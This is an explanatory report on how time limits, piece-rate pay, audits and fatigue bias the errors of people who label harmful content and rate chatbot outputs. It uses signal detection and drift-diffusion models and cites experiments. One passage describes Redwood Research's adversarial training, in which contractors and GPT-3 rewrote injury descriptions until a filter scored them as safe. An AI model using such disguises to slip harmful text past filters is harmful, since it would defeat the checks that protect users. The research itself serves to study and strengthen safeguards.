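# How time pressure, pay and fatigue affect the accuracy of people who label harmful content

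## Who labels harmful content, and how is the work paced, paid and checked?

Content labelers are paid to decide whether items such as posts, videos or chatbot answers are acceptable under a written guideline. Labelers who judge posts on a live platform are called moderators, and those who score the outputs of AI models are called raters.

Platforms use the verdicts mainly to remove content, although software now does most of the removing. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Human moderators handle what the software misses. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) counts 3,738 moderators for the European Union, down from 6,354 in October 2024. At Meta, AI handled half of all review tasks by June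 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the company's goal as 90% by the end of the year, though this is a share of tasks, not of staff as the title suggests. Meta (2026) expects software to take over repetitive review of graphic material, while people keep the riskiest decisions and also train and evaluate the software. If that happens, the items that still reach a person will be harder on average, and more of the human verdicts will be used to train or evaluate software.

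The other main use of labels is to train filters, or classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples to score new items by how likely they are to be unacceptable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter with a deliberately simple rule. A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from stories, and the filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Labelers read each excerpt with its continuation and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the continuation contained an injury.

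The team, at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, then turned to adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave and the developers retrain the model on what they find. Contractors wrote continuations that described injuries but that the filter scored as safe. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased them. Contractors then used a tool that suggested word swaps to lower the filter's score further. A person had to judge every attempt, because no program could reliably tell whether a rewritten sentence still described an injury. A program that could would have been a better filter than the one being trained. The method depends on someone being able to recognize catastrophic outputs during training. If a labeler marks a deliberately disguised injury as safe, the filter learns to treat that disguise as harmless.

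Developers train chatbots to avoid producing harmful content in a similar way. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, labelers work in the later stages of training, after a model has learned from large amounts of raw text. They mark example answers as right or wrong and rank alternative answers so that the developer can train the model to give answers more like the ones people preferred.

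### Who does the work

Crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen and Remotasks post small tasks online for anyone who qualifies. The workers are independent contractors, usually paid per completed item (a piece rate) instead of per hour. Some of these platforms time each task and reassign it if the worker doesn't finish in time. Privacy International reports that, according to former staff of Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks, pay there varied with the number of available workers and the urgency of the job.

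Outsourcing firms put their workers in an office, mostly on short contracts, under team leaders and quality auditors. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes outsourcing firms and crowd platforms as the two dominant arrangements in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. In-house teams are smaller and work more closely with the engineers who use the labels. Companies keep these teams for sensitive material. Some employers also hire experts, such as doctors to label medical answers. These arrangements can overlap. Redwood Research recruited contractors through the platforms Upwork and Surge and through a Facebook post, and let its own staff overrule them. It ended up with more than 100 labelers, 25 of whom produced over 95% of the labels.

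Pay for similar work varies widely by country. GIZ cites about $15 an hour for contractors in the United States who worked on ChatGPT, and under $2 for workers in Kenya who did comparable tasks for the same company.

### From the queue to the audit

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes how moderators handled each item at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the outsourcing firm Cognizant moderated Facebook and Instagram. It is based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. Facebook replied that their stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors, so the article is better evidence of the procedure than of how typical the atmosphere was.

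A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel reviews posts that arrive in no particular order. He decides whether each one breaks the rules and, if so, which rule. If he is right to remove a post but gives the wrong reason, that counts as an error. He spends less than 30 seconds on each post and reviews up to 400 a day. He can raise his hand and ask a colleague who knows the policy better, but that takes time.

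Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 verdicts for audit. A quality-assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged those items again, and full-time Facebook employees checked some of the second judgments. The accuracy score was the share of audited verdicts that matched the auditor's. Facebook's target was 95%, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Miguel could appeal when the auditor marked him wrong, and moderators had good reason to appeal because a score below 95% put their jobs at risk. Disputes with quality reviewers also took up moderators' time and attention, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024).

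Redwood checked its labelers differently. Each had to label ten snippets that staff had already labeled. Items with known answers are called check items, and an employer can also mix them into the ordinary queue without telling labelers. Staff audited some of the later labels. Two people labeled every item in the final test data, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The training data was checked less, and 89% of its snippets were each labeled by only one person.

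Some checks come from outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how reviewers at this dispute body reread an item and decide whether the platform followed its own policies.

Bodies that rule on disputed moderation decisions see only the cases users bring, and they may rule for the user by default if they do not receive the content within 30 days. The share of decisions they overturn is therefore not an error rate.

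### What an accuracy score measures

A miss is an unacceptable item that the labeler passes, and a false alarm is an acceptable item that the labeler flags. Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable items the labeler catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable items the labeler passes. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, the share of items in the queue that are unacceptable.

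Prevalence can differ wildly between queues. In the data of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers found an injury in 2.4% of ordinary continuations and in 84% of those that contractors had rewritten to fool the filters in the final test. Take an imaginary labeler with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, who judges 10,000 items at each prevalence:

| | 2.4% unacceptable | 84% unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
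| Unacceptable items | 240 | 8,400 |
| Misses | 24 | 840 |
| False alarms | 195 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy of someone who passes everything | 97.6% | 16.0% |

The labeler is equally good in both columns. In the first column, someone who clicked "acceptable" 10,000 times without reading anything would do almost as well and easily exceed a 95% target.

Calculating those figures requires knowing the right answers, but a workplace score only measures how often a moderator agrees with an auditor. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If the moderator and the auditor both allow an obvious heroin sale, he explained, the decision counts as correct. Moderators can also lose points on posts they were right to remove or leave up, either because they understood the post better than the auditor or because they removed it under the wrong rule. A score of 92% therefore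 does not mean that 8% of the posts were wrongly removed or left up.

Chance also affects scores from samples this small. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run, and the weekly audit covers 55 decisions. Three mismatches would put the moderator below the target, and chance alone would produce three or more in about half of all weeks. Pooling the scores of many moderators reduces this noise but doesn't correct for mistakes that moderators and auditors share.

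Published figures should be read with similar care. To estimate what share of its removals were justified, Meta has people relabel a sample of removed items, sometimes in pairs with a third person as tie-breaker (*Precision*, 2025). Meta acknowledges that these people make mistakes too. The sample contains only items that Meta acted on, so it can't show how many it missed. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for its moderation systems. Even rates that high leave many errors at scale. Meta once told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board pointed out that 99% accuracy would still mean a million mistakes a day.

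Comparisons between people and software also rely on someone's judgment of the correct labels. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations, while employees complain of wrongful removals. What counts as a mistake in such a test depends on who labeled the test items and how carefully.

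### When careful readers disagree

Facebook wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that two people who review the same post should, in theory, always reach the same decision, but it conceded that judgments vary where a policy is not prescriptive enough. Even when deciding whether a sentence contained an injury, Redwood's paired labelers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary items and 10.2% of adversarial ones.

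"Error" therefore has to mean a decision that differs from the one a careful reading of the same guideline would give, even if the guideline is a bad one. Miguel left up a post that called for the sterilization of autistic people, which he found offensive, because Facebook's rules at the time did not list autism as a protected characteristic. Removing it would have been a false alarm under those rules, so anyone who objects to the outcome is objecting to the rules.

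Careful readers of the same guideline sometimes disagree about an item without either side being wrong. Working conditions can still affect how such items are labeled. If half of unhurried readers flag an item but only a third of hurried readers do, hurrying has changed the data even though no individual label is wrong. Employers also decide how to record doubt. When Redwood trained the filter, it treated "Unsure" as injurious to make the filter more cautious.

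### Four conditions that arrive together

Time per item is the most visible working condition that might affect a moderator's verdict. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites earlier research in which moderators often had about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes made thousands of decisions in a shift. How moderators are paid, by the item or by the hour, and how much they are paid might each affect accuracy independently. Other working conditions include hours, breaks and how repetitive the queue is. Miguel had two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" a day.

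Moderators vary widely in how often they see content they find distressing. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of 160 moderators at one international company, the most common answer was less than once a month, but 28.7% saw such content every day and another 21.3% every week. A study of "moderators" in general can therefore mix people with very different exposure.

At many workplaces, these conditions occur together. GIZ describes workers who have seconds for each item and hundreds or thousands of items in the queue. They can lose bonuses worth 50 to 70% of their pay if they fall below a performance threshold, and they often have to meet accuracy targets of 98 or 99%. Some also judge graphic material. GIZ drew on interviews, consultations and other organizations' investigations, which establish that these conditions occur together but not how often. Where there are productivity quotas, workers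 must also keep up the required pace to keep their jobs.

This makes a simple comparison between workplaces hard to interpret. Suppose labelers on a piece rate miss more harmful content than labelers on an hourly wage somewhere else. They probably also work faster and skip more breaks, and they may see different items and come from a different labor market. The piece rate may cause some of that speed, and a comparison that holds speed constant would then hide part of its effect. The effects of exposure are also hard to isolate, because people who cannot bear graphic material tend to leave. Labelers who remain after two years may differ from newcomers because of what they have seen or because of who quit.

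An experimenter can avoid much of this by randomly assigning labelers to a short or long time limit while keeping pay, material and session length the same. Such experiments are less realistic, though, because a volunteer who labels mild posts for an hour, with no job to lose, works under very different conditions from someone on the Phoenix production floor.

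## How can a working condition push errors in one direction?

A hurried or tired labeler will probably make more mistakes, but the extra mistakes need not split evenly between misses and false alarms. If they tend to go in the same direction across items or labelers, they are systematic errors, and collecting more labels doesn't average them out. The direction depends on what labelers do when they lack the time, the energy or a reason to examine an item fully.

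### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they flag an item. It assumes that every item gives the labeler some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful items give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The labeler chooses a threshold, called the criterion, and flags every item with more evidence than that. Discrimination, which is how well the labeler can tell the two groups apart, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

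Two rates are enough to calculate both. The hit rate H is the labeler's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus the specificity:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here d' is discrimination and c is the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. When c is zero, the criterion lies halfway between the two groups. A positive c means the labeler wants more evidence than that before flagging. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute such measures for several common tasks.

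Suppose a labeler flags 2% of acceptable items, and under a new quota her hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75 while her false alarm rate stays the same. Her d' drops from about 3.34 to 2.73, and c rises from about 0.39 to 0.69. Her cutoff has not moved, since she still flags 2% of acceptable items. But c measures the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between acceptable and unacceptable items, and that midpoint has shifted because unacceptable items now look milder to her. The rise in c therefore doesn't show that she has become more cautious.

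Her hit rate could have fallen to 0.75 for other reasons, and the false alarms would then look different:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 90% | 2% | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Unacceptable items look milder, cutoff stays put | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| She only becomes stricter about evidence | 75% | 0.4% | 3.34 | 0.99 |
| She only discriminates less well, c unchanged | 75% | 7.4% | 2.12 | 0.39 |

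These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that, in experiments where people watch for rare targets, a stricter criterion looks the same as poorer discrimination when false alarms are close to zero from the start, because they have no room to fall. An employer who gave this labeler 100 acceptable check items would expect about two false alarms before the quota. Seven afterwards would be a fairly clear sign of trouble, but 100 items are too few to tell a true rate of 2% from one of 0.4%.

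A condition can also move the criterion the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, sometimes with a written account of how another AI had supposedly verified the choice. The models caught nearly all the planted errors with or without the account. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the models barely changed. Because the experiment tested only software, it is not evidence about tired people, but it illustrates how a change in presentation alone can add false alarms without adding misses.

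### Prevalence and penalties

There is no single correct place for the criterion. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, work out the value of each possible criterion from three things: how much the two groups overlap, how common each is, and what the person gains or loses by each kind of right and wrong verdict. The best criterion is the one with the highest expected value. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same theory to people who check AI output, and give the rule as a ratio. In words:

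β = (acceptable items ÷ unacceptable items) × (stakes on an acceptable item ÷ stakes on an unacceptable item)

The stakes on an item are the reward for judging it correctly plus the penalty for getting it wrong. The labeler should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unacceptable item as from an acceptable one.

If 1% of the items in a queue are unacceptable and the employer counts every error equally, β is 99. A labeler with the original d' of 3.34 who wanted the highest possible accuracy score would catch only 61% of the unacceptable items and flag about 0.1% of the acceptable ones, and she would be right 99.5% of the time. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, she would be right 97.9% of the time, so an accuracy bonus would reward her for missing more unacceptable items. The criterion that produces the higher hit rate would be justified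 only if the stakes on an unacceptable item were about 27 times those on an acceptable one.

When most items are unacceptable, the bias reverses toward flagging. If 84% of the items were unacceptable, as in the rewritten continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used to test their filters, the same person would be most accurate overall if she caught over 98% of the unacceptable items and wrongly flagged 12% of the acceptable ones.

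Real labelers don't follow the formula exactly. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adjust their criterion to the payoffs an experimenter sets, so the formula predicts the direction of the shift in errors better than its size. The details of a scoring scheme also matter. In Phoenix, the penalty for citing the wrong rule made removing a post riskier than a count of misses and false alarms would suggest.

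### Deciding on less evidence

Signal detection theory doesn't describe how the evidence builds up while the labeler looks at an item. The drift-diffusion model does. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, describe it as a running total R that changes in small steps:

next R = current R + v + random noise

The drift *v* is the average strength of the evidence. A person decides when the accumulated evidence reaches one of two boundaries. For a labeler, the boundary at 0 could stand for "acceptable" and the boundary at *a* for "unacceptable". When the boundaries are far apart, decisions are slow and consistent. Under time pressure, people move the boundaries closer together, so they decide on less evidence, while the drift stays about the same.

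If the running total of evidence starts halfway between the two decision boundaries, narrowing them makes every verdict more random, so misses and false alarms both rise. If the total starts closer to one boundary, noise alone will often carry it over that boundary after the boundaries narrow, which pushes errors in that direction. Chen and Krajbich tested this with 102 people, who chose repeatedly between more money for themselves and more for a stranger. When they had to choose within two seconds, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. Simulations reproduced the pattern only when the starting point leaned towards each person's usual choice. Choices about sharing money have no correct answer, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't measure labeling errors.

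How large could the effect on a labeler be? If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time and the total starts at a height r above the "acceptable" boundary, the chance that she flags an unacceptable item is

(1 − e^(−2vr)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

For an acceptable item, the drift is −v instead of v. With v = 1, halving the distance between the boundaries from 3 to 1.5 has the following effects:

| | Boundaries 3 apart | Boundaries 1.5 apart |
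|---|---|---|
| Start halfway: misses | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Start halfway: false alarms | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Start 0.25 closer to "acceptable": misses | 8.0% | 33.5% |
| Start 0.25 closer to "acceptable": false alarms | 2.8% | 9.0% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a small lean toward one answer matters much more when the labeler hurries. Both kinds of error rise, but misses rise far more than false alarms. If the labeler started nearer to "unacceptable", false alarms would rise far more than misses.

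Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who keep making the same choice begin each decision already leaning towards it, to save time. In a queue of mostly harmless posts, that choice would be "acceptable". A labeler who sees only posts that a filter has already flagged might lean towards "harmful" instead.

A time limit may also affect items that the labeler would have finished quickly anyway. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* compared trials with equal response times and found lower accuracy under the tighter schedule. A lower boundary in the model can reproduce this. So even if labelers reach most verdicts well within a limit, an employer can't conclude that the limit is harmless.

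Labelers can use only part of the time per item to decide. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into taking in the item, deciding, and carrying out the response. If loading a post and finding the right button take five seconds, cutting the time per item from 15 seconds to 10 halves the time left to decide.

### Settling for the cheapest label

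In the drift-diffusion model, the labeler tries to judge every item, but survey researchers have long dealt with people who don't. Jon Krosnick used the word "satisficing" for giving a satisfactory answer because the best one would take too much effort. In the weaker form, respondents think about the question incompletely or in a biased way, while in the stronger form they don't think about it at all. Satisficing can lead people to choose the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, or answer "don't know".

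When a labeler accepts a form's default answer without reading the item, the default determines which kind of error she makes. Suppose she normally catches 90% of unacceptable items and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, but now accepts a default of "acceptable" without reading on one item in six. She would then catch 75% of unacceptable items and wrongly flag 1.7% of acceptable ones. If the default were "unacceptable" and she accepted it just as often, she would catch about 92% of unacceptable items but wrongly flag 18% of acceptable ones.

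The default can be whichever label takes the least work, even if no button is preselected. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, so it missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Its accuracy was 68%, against 66% in the other group, and there was no difference in a model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Judged on accuracy alone, the extra typing would have seemed harmless or even helpful.

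Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, found a similar pattern with hateful and offensive posts, although its cause is less clear. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. The version with the fewest clicks showed "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen and let people tick both of the first two. It produced the lowest share of hate speech labels, 26.8% against 28.2 to 33.5% in the other versions, and the fewest labels for offensive language. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories side by side may have made them draw a sharper line between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no agreed set of correct labels, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that people missed hateful or offensive posts.

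Many moderation tools make flagging a post more work than passing it, because the moderator must also say which rule the post breaks. Satisficing would then lead to misses. If a company instead required a written reason for passing a risky item, satisficing would lead to false alarms. An "Unsure" button also lets labelers save effort, and its effect depends on how the label is counted. Redwood Research counted "Unsure" as injurious, so a labeler there who clicked it to save effort would have added false alarms. On a team that treated unsure items as acceptable, the same click would have led to misses.

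### Stopping before the end

Long items create a separate problem because the harm may be in a single sentence, which a labeler who stops early can miss. If that sentence is equally likely to appear anywhere in the text, and she reads only the first five-sixths and approves whatever looks fine by then, she can catch at most five-sixths of the harmful items she would otherwise have caught. A hit rate of 90% would fall to 75% at best, even if she judged the sentences she read just as well as before.

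Passing an item properly also takes more reading than flagging it. A labeler who finds a clear violation in the second line can flag the item at once, but she has to read to the end before she can pass it. Skimming therefore saves time mostly on the items she passes, and it tends to make her miss violations.

The exceptions are items whose ending makes a bad beginning acceptable. Kern and colleagues' instructions to labelers include a tweet that doesn't count as hate speech because it quotes a slur to object to it. In a longer post, the objection may come several paragraphs after the quotation, and a labeler who stops at the slur raises a false alarm. The same can happen when a chatbot repeats a dangerous request at length before declining it. If the chatbot instead opens with warnings and then gives the dangerous instructions, a labeler who stops early produces a miss. The effect of incomplete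 reading on a dataset therefore depends on where the decisive passages tend to be, which a developer can check in a sample of texts.

### Why the accuracy score barely moves

Suppose labelers judge 10,000 chatbot outputs, of which 1% are unacceptable. Their specificity is 98% throughout, and their sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%:

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 100 unacceptable outputs | 10 | 25 |
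| False alarms among 9,900 acceptable outputs | 198 | 198 |
| All errors | 208 | 223 |
| Accuracy | 97.92% | 97.77% |

Two and a half times as many harmful outputs get through, but accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. A weekly audit of 55 random verdicts, about the size of the Phoenix audits, could not detect this change. In more than half of weeks, the sample from this queue would contain no unacceptable items.

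The problem also arises when prevalence is less extreme. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a dataset in which workers judged whether web links were relevant to a name in a news article, and 78% of the links were irrelevant. Anyone biased towards "irrelevant" would score well on this dataset, so the paper recommends accuracy measures that cover every possible cutoff instead of a single one. Its model also describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the worker chooses each label for each true category. With two categories, this amounts to reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

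### What extra labelers can repair

Developers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. If three labelers err independently and each misses a share m of the unacceptable items, the majority misses

3m² − 2m³

If careful labelers have a sensitivity of 90%, m is 0.10 and a majority vote of three misses 2.8% of harmful items. If hurried labelers have a sensitivity of 75%, the majority misses 15.6%. Voting still helps the hurried labelers, but three of them together miss more than one careful labeler alone. It would take 13 hurried labelers to do at least as well as three careful ones, which could easily use up the money the employer saved by hurrying them.

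This calculation assumes that the labelers miss different items. If everyone who hurries stops reading at the same point, they all miss whatever comes after it. Suppose that all hurried labelers miss the same 15% of unacceptable items for this reason, and that each also misses some of the others at random, so that individual sensitivity is again 75%. A majority vote of three labelers then misses 18.3% of unacceptable items instead of 15.6%. Adding more labelers brings the figure closer to 15%, but never below it.

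Changing the voting rule doesn't help with these items either. If one flag out of three were enough to count an output as unacceptable, hurried labelers who err independently would miss only 1.6% of the harmful ones, but false alarms in the queue of 10,000 would rise from about 12 to 582. The 15% that nobody flags would still get through. A majority vote also fails to remove shared false alarms, such as the quoted slur.

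More elaborate methods of combining labels have the same limit. Venanzi and colleagues point out that simple majority voting gives every worker equal weight, whereas a method based on confusion matrices can detect that a labeler rarely flags anything and give her flags more weight. This corrects for biases that differ between labelers. But the basic version of the method assumes that labelers' judgments are independent given the true label, which is false when they all skip the same passage.

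Shared errors can also be mistaken for accurate labels. If labelers all overlook the same sentence, they will agree, and a developer who measures quality by agreement will count their label among the most reliable. Beck and colleagues raise this concern about people who review the same AI suggestions. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people reviewed such suggestions than when they labeled from scratch. A second labeler with the same time limit and form will often repeat the first one's mistake. Someone with enough time to finish the text is more likely to catch the mistake, provided the developer also sends her items on which everyone agreed.

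## Do time limits make labels worse?

The drift-diffusion model predicts that a tight enough time limit will reduce accuracy, but it doesn't predict how tight the limit must be for a given task. In several experiments, labelers worked much faster under a limit with little or no loss of accuracy, while in others a limit clearly made labels less accurate.

### Limits that did little harm

Search engine developers pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, and use the judgments to compare search systems. As in moderation, the labeler reads a text, applies a written description and picks a label. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, gave crowd workers different amounts of time per document and compared their labels with those of editors. Limiting the time improved agreement with the editors, which was highest at 25 to 30 seconds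 per document.

Shorter time limits may improve accuracy by keeping people's minds on the task. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which shorter limits reduced distracted browsing during online searches, and a study of students whose reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure but declined under severe pressure. A limit may also exclude answers from people who have left the task. Venanzi and colleagues measured how long crowd workers in the United States took to check web links, and found lower accuracy among answers that took less than 80 seconds or more than 25 minutes. The slowest workers had probably been doing something else. Both explanations depend on distraction, so they give little reason to expect a benefit for a moderator who already works without pause.

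Lim and colleagues ran their own experiment with photographs of dogs. They randomly assigned 30 online workers to see each photograph for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds. The workers first studied 500 labeled examples and passed a test, then sorted 250 new photographs into ten breeds. Each photograph disappeared when its time was up, but workers could take as long as they liked to answer. If two similar terrier breeds count as one, accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at 1,000 and 96.0% at 2,500.

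One second was therefore enough for most photographs. The slight drop at 2,500 milliseconds may be due to boredom, as the team suggests. Workers could not answer before the time was up, and four of the ten in that group complained about the wait. With only ten people per group, the drop may also be due to chance.

The team then tested whether voting could correct the errors. They repeatedly drew three workers from a group, kept the photographs on which a two-thirds majority agreed, and checked those labels. Even at 100 milliseconds, 99.6% of the agreed labels were right, but only 161 of the 250 photographs reached a consensus, compared with 212 at 1,000 milliseconds. Many of the photographs left out were difficult, and someone would still have to look at them for longer. When the dog was small in the frame, workers who had 100 milliseconds labelled only 68.8% of the photographs correctly,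 against 95.0% for workers who had a full second. A dataset made only of the agreed labels could therefore contain too few photographs in which the dog is small in the frame.

This filter also works less well when there are only two labels. If three labelers choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", at least two will always agree, so a two-thirds rule sets nothing aside. The employer would have to require unanimity to set any items aside.

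*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested time limits on a much longer text. The team wanted to know whether arguments for competing answers help people judge an answer they have no time to check fully. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They had either the story alone, the story with selected quotations, or the story with quotations and an argument for each answer. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy changed very little and was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Extra time helped most when judges had only the story.

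Reading 5,000 words takes most people about 20 minutes, so even the longest limit only let the judges search the story for clues. An extra minute made little difference, but the judges might have done much better with enough time to read the whole story.

### When accuracy stays the same but the errors change

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, asked 48 people, nearly all students, to judge 120 newspaper articles each for relevance to a given topic. Half of the articles were relevant. People saw either the full article or a paragraph an algorithm had chosen, and the text disappeared after 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

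| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 9.0 s | 12.3 s | 17.0 s |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Relevant articles judged relevant | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Irrelevant articles judged relevant | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| d', full articles | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| d', excerpts | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance, but the rise in false alarms from 23% to 30% was not. Under the shortest limit, people needed less evidence to call an article relevant. On the scale from the previous section, their criterion c fell from 0.20 with a 60-second limit to 0.03 with a 15-second limit. The thesis reports this shift in the wrong direction because its formula for the criterion lacks a minus sign.

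Accuracy held up partly because half of the articles were relevant, so saying "relevant" more readily also produced more correct answers. If only 5% had been relevant and people had made errors at the same rates, accuracy would have been 76% with the 60-second limit and 70% with the 15-second limit. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which reports a study of the same design with 60 participants, concludes that a 15-second limit speeds up judging without significantly affecting its quality. That conclusion may not hold for a moderation queue in which nearly everything is acceptable.

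Hurried people leaned towards "relevant". The articles came from search results, so even irrelevant ones could look relevant at first glance. Across all time limits, participants wrongly accepted about 35% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly, compared with 15% of those ranked lower. For one topic, an article counted as relevant only if it described the smuggling of ten or more people. A hurried reader could easily recognize the subject and answer before checking the number.

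### Limits that reduced accuracy

Judging whether news is true is closer to moderation, since platforms also have rules on misinformation. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 Americans judge 32 headlines each, half of them false, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Participants were randomly assigned to have either no time limit or six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median of 6.9 seconds in an untimed pilot.

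Accuracy was 72.7% without the time limit and 69.6% with it. Discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups tended to call headlines false, and the limit did not measurably change this tendency. Hurried participants therefore believed more false headlines and rejected more true ones, which would mean more misses and more false alarms if the task had been to flag false news.

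Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, found a more one-sided effect. For two weeks, 110 people received three news items a day on their phones. Each item was an original headline, a version paraphrased by an AI model, or a version into which the model had inserted false information. People had either seven seconds or unlimited time, assigned at random, to read the item. They then rated how accurate it seemed from 1 to 5, with no time limit. The reading limit raised the average rating of false items by 0.22 points but had no significant effect on the rating of true ones. A labeler looking for false news would have missed more of it under the limit, but would not have wrongly flagged more true news.

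The two results may differ because the studies used different kinds of false items. Many people are probably suspicious of a dubious political headline, and Sultan and colleagues' participants leaned towards "false" even without a time limit. The false items that people read on their phones were altered versions of real news, so a reader who skipped over the invented detail had little reason to doubt the rest.

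This would also fit the relevance judgments, where hurried people may have relied on first impressions. If so, hurried moderators would tend to approve harmful posts written in polite language and remove harmless ones that quote a slur. A time limit could then cause the same labelers to miss harmful posts in one queue and wrongly flag harmless ones in another.

The effect of a time limit also depends on how hard the items are. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022), 24 people labeled small images. Half saw a five-second timer and were told to go with their intuition when unsure. The others had no timer and were told to be careful. Both groups labeled 97.6% of handwritten digits correctly. On pictures of clothes, where a pullover can look like a T-shirt, the careful group scored 76.8% and the quick group 72.1%. On hard-to-read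 Japanese handwriting, the careful group took almost twice as long but scored 60.1%, not significantly better than the quick group's 58.1%.

Extra time helped when people could work out the answer but not see it at a glance. Image classifiers trained on the careful group's clothing labels were also about two to five percentage points more accurate than those trained on the quick group's. But the careful group earned 1.5 times as much, so extra time may not explain the whole difference.

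### Patent examiners with half the time

Unlike these participants, US patent examiners have to meet a quota week after week, and they get less time for each application when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment, a comparison that arises from ordinary events without a researcher assigning anyone to a group.

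A patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, including reading it, searching for similar earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and dealing with the reply. The Patent Office sets the number of hours according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. For applications in artificial intelligence, examiners had 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. In one of the simplest fields, they had 19.7 hours at the lowest grade and 10.2 at the highest.

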